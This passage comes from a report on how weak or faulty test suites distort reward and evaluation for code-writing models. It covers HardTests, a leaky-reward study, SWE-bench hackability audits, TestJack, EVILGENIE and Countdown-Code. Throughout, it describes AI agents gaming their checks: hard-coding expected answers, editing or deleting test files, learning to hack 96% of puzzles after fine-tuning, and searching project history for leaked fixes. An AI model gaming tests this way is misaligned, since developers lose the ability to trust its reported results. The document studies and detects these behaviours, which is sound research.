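| CodeContests | 92.6 | 63.9 | 39.3 | 10.8 | 51.6 |
| TACO | 96.4 | 76.0 | 53.8 | 17.8 | 61.0 |
| HardTests | 95.2 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.9 | 79.2 |

On the hardest problems, fewer than one in five programs that passed TACO's tests were correct. HardTests tripled that share and also accepted more of the correct programs, 95% compared with 90% for TACO.

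Larger and harder inputs made the tests more precise. When a language model wrote the test inputs directly, precision on the hardest problems was 8%. Adding inputs from generator programs, which can produce large random cases, raised it to 48%, and adding inputs designed to defeat brute force and other flawed approaches raised it to 56%. Several human-written solutions then supplied the expected outputs, and the pipeline kept the outputs on which they agreed.

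Precision is lower on hard problems partly because correct programs are rare there. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If half of a model's programs are correct, 95% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% are correct, 17% of those that pass are correct. If none are correct, every program that passes is wrong. Checking therefore matters most for a model's first full pass on a hard problem.

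Large values of k make this worse. If each attempt at an unsolved problem has a 0.5% chance of producing a wrong program that passes the tests, the measured pass@128 will be about 47%, although the true figure is zero.

### Do weak tests spoil the training too?

Weak tests certainly distort the measurement, but experiments disagree on how much they harm the model. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with a binary reward, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

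| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The better tests helped mostly at k = 10, where the lead was 7.6 points, or eight problems. But each set of tests had only one run.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a more careful comparison and found that weak tests did almost no harm. The experiment used 250 short Python problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds for each set of tests. One reward used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 generated tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the held-out scores differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang estimated the likely loss at less than 0.75 points.

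Some wrong programs earned reward. Just under half of the programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones had confirmed bugs. But the starting model already made the same mistakes, and training did not make them more common. The models were small and trained on short problems for only 400 steps, so the result may not hold for hard contest problems, where a larger share of passing programs is wrong.

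Zhang also describes a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. The starting model writes 16 programs for each problem, and the developer counts those that pass the weak tests but fail stronger ones. This count predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80).

### Audits of software tests, and repairs that fail

Tests for software repair tasks have similar gaps. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the problem. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When shown part of the reference patch, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Without that part, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

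A program that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong, because a task may allow several solutions. Counting only differences on inputs that the task description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The comparison with the reference also removed false alarms, since some of the supposed cheats turned out to be the correct fix.

Having a language model write more tests could help, but most of the new tests in this audit were faulty. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Rajan examined six of the failing tests and found a definite bug in each, such as a wrong class name, an argument passed twice, or an expectation opposite to the documented behaviour. Used in training, a test like this would make a solvable problem look impossible.

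A second model, acting as judge, did not reliably catch the errors. In one run it judged 7 of 8 tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Each new test should therefore be run on both the reference patch, where it must pass, and the wrong patch it is meant to block, where it must fail.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes new tests for each passing attempt instead of once per task. An agent lists what the task requires, looks for a requirement that the attempt may violate and writes a test for it. The method keeps the test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second agent checks that the task asks for the behaviour being tested. Of 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed such a test, which lowered the overall solve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

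These rates depend heavily on the method. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the DeepSWE benchmark, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 (0.9%) on a later version. Rajan audited different attempts, required several model reviews to agree, and presents the count as a lower bound. The gap is too wide for either figure to be a good estimate of how many solutions are wrong.

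A developer comparing two models can still use tests written for particular attempts, but should write them for both models' programs and run every test on both sets of programs. Otherwise the model whose programs got more scrutiny will look worse.

### Detecting hard-coded answers

Some programs pass tests because they contain the expected answers. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect this: holding back some of the tests, checking for changes to the test files, and having language models review the final programs. The researchers gave coding agents 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where they could read and change most of the tests. They held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and examined the flagged cases by hand.

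Held-out tests produced errors in both directions. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks and three used a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other rule-of-thumb programs passed both the visible and the held-out tests, which came from the same collection and so shared the same gaps.

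Model judges did better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case. But the whole comparison had only 12 confirmed cases, and nobody reviewed every unflagged program. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges do worse on large software projects. The file check found one edit and five deletions of test files, all by the same agent, and none made a wrong program pass.

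Held-out tests still help protect a score from programs that hard-code answers. On problems with sound tests, no such program passed all of them. A model judge is more useful for finding out whether training has taught the model to try hard-coding.

In these November 2025 results, agents rarely hard-coded answers on sound problems. Codex with GPT-5 did so on 0.7% of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 on 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, the same agents hard-coded answers to four, three and two, respectively. Faulty tests therefore waste a problem and can also give a model practice at cheating.

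### When the measured reward and the true reward part ways

Hacking is easiest to study where a computer can also check whether the real goal was met. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can change both its solution file and the test file. The measured reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the model's expression solves the original puzzle. A rollout with a measured reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack.

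Two of eight models learned to hack with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 successful examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the puzzles. Its measured reward rose while its true reward collapsed, so training would have looked successful from the measured reward alone.

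Removing the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78. This matters for anyone who warms up a model on solutions that passed a set of tests, since the 1.2% of examples that were hacks had passed too.

The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, where the models saw only some of the tests. Among programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that a model judge classed as hacking rose from 4% to 41%. Khalifa and colleagues used a judge because a program that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones may simply have a bug.

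### Agents that look for the known solution

A held-out test cannot catch an agent that finds and copies the correct fix, because the copy passes. Tasks built from public software projects carry this risk because later versions of the project contain the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the later versions, blocked the network and recorded whether agents still searched for the fix. Eight models attempted 20 tasks from three large projects, three times each.

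Nearly all the models searched for the answer on some tasks. They typically tried to solve the task first, then searched the project's history, and some went on to search its internal storage or the rest of the computer. At least one model searched for the answer on all but two tasks, and those two were among the easier ones by the study's measure. Models are thus most likely to search for the answer on difficult tasks, where a developer most hopes to see a real gain.

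The study records only attempts to find leaked answers, because there were none to find. Gui argues that the models learned to look for them in training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment did not test this. A developer can check for leaks by reading the commands the model ran on newly solved tasks, though a list of forbidden commands would also flag legitimate work. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, met the study's criteria on one task by inspecting installed packages, but the task was to repair a faulty build configuration.
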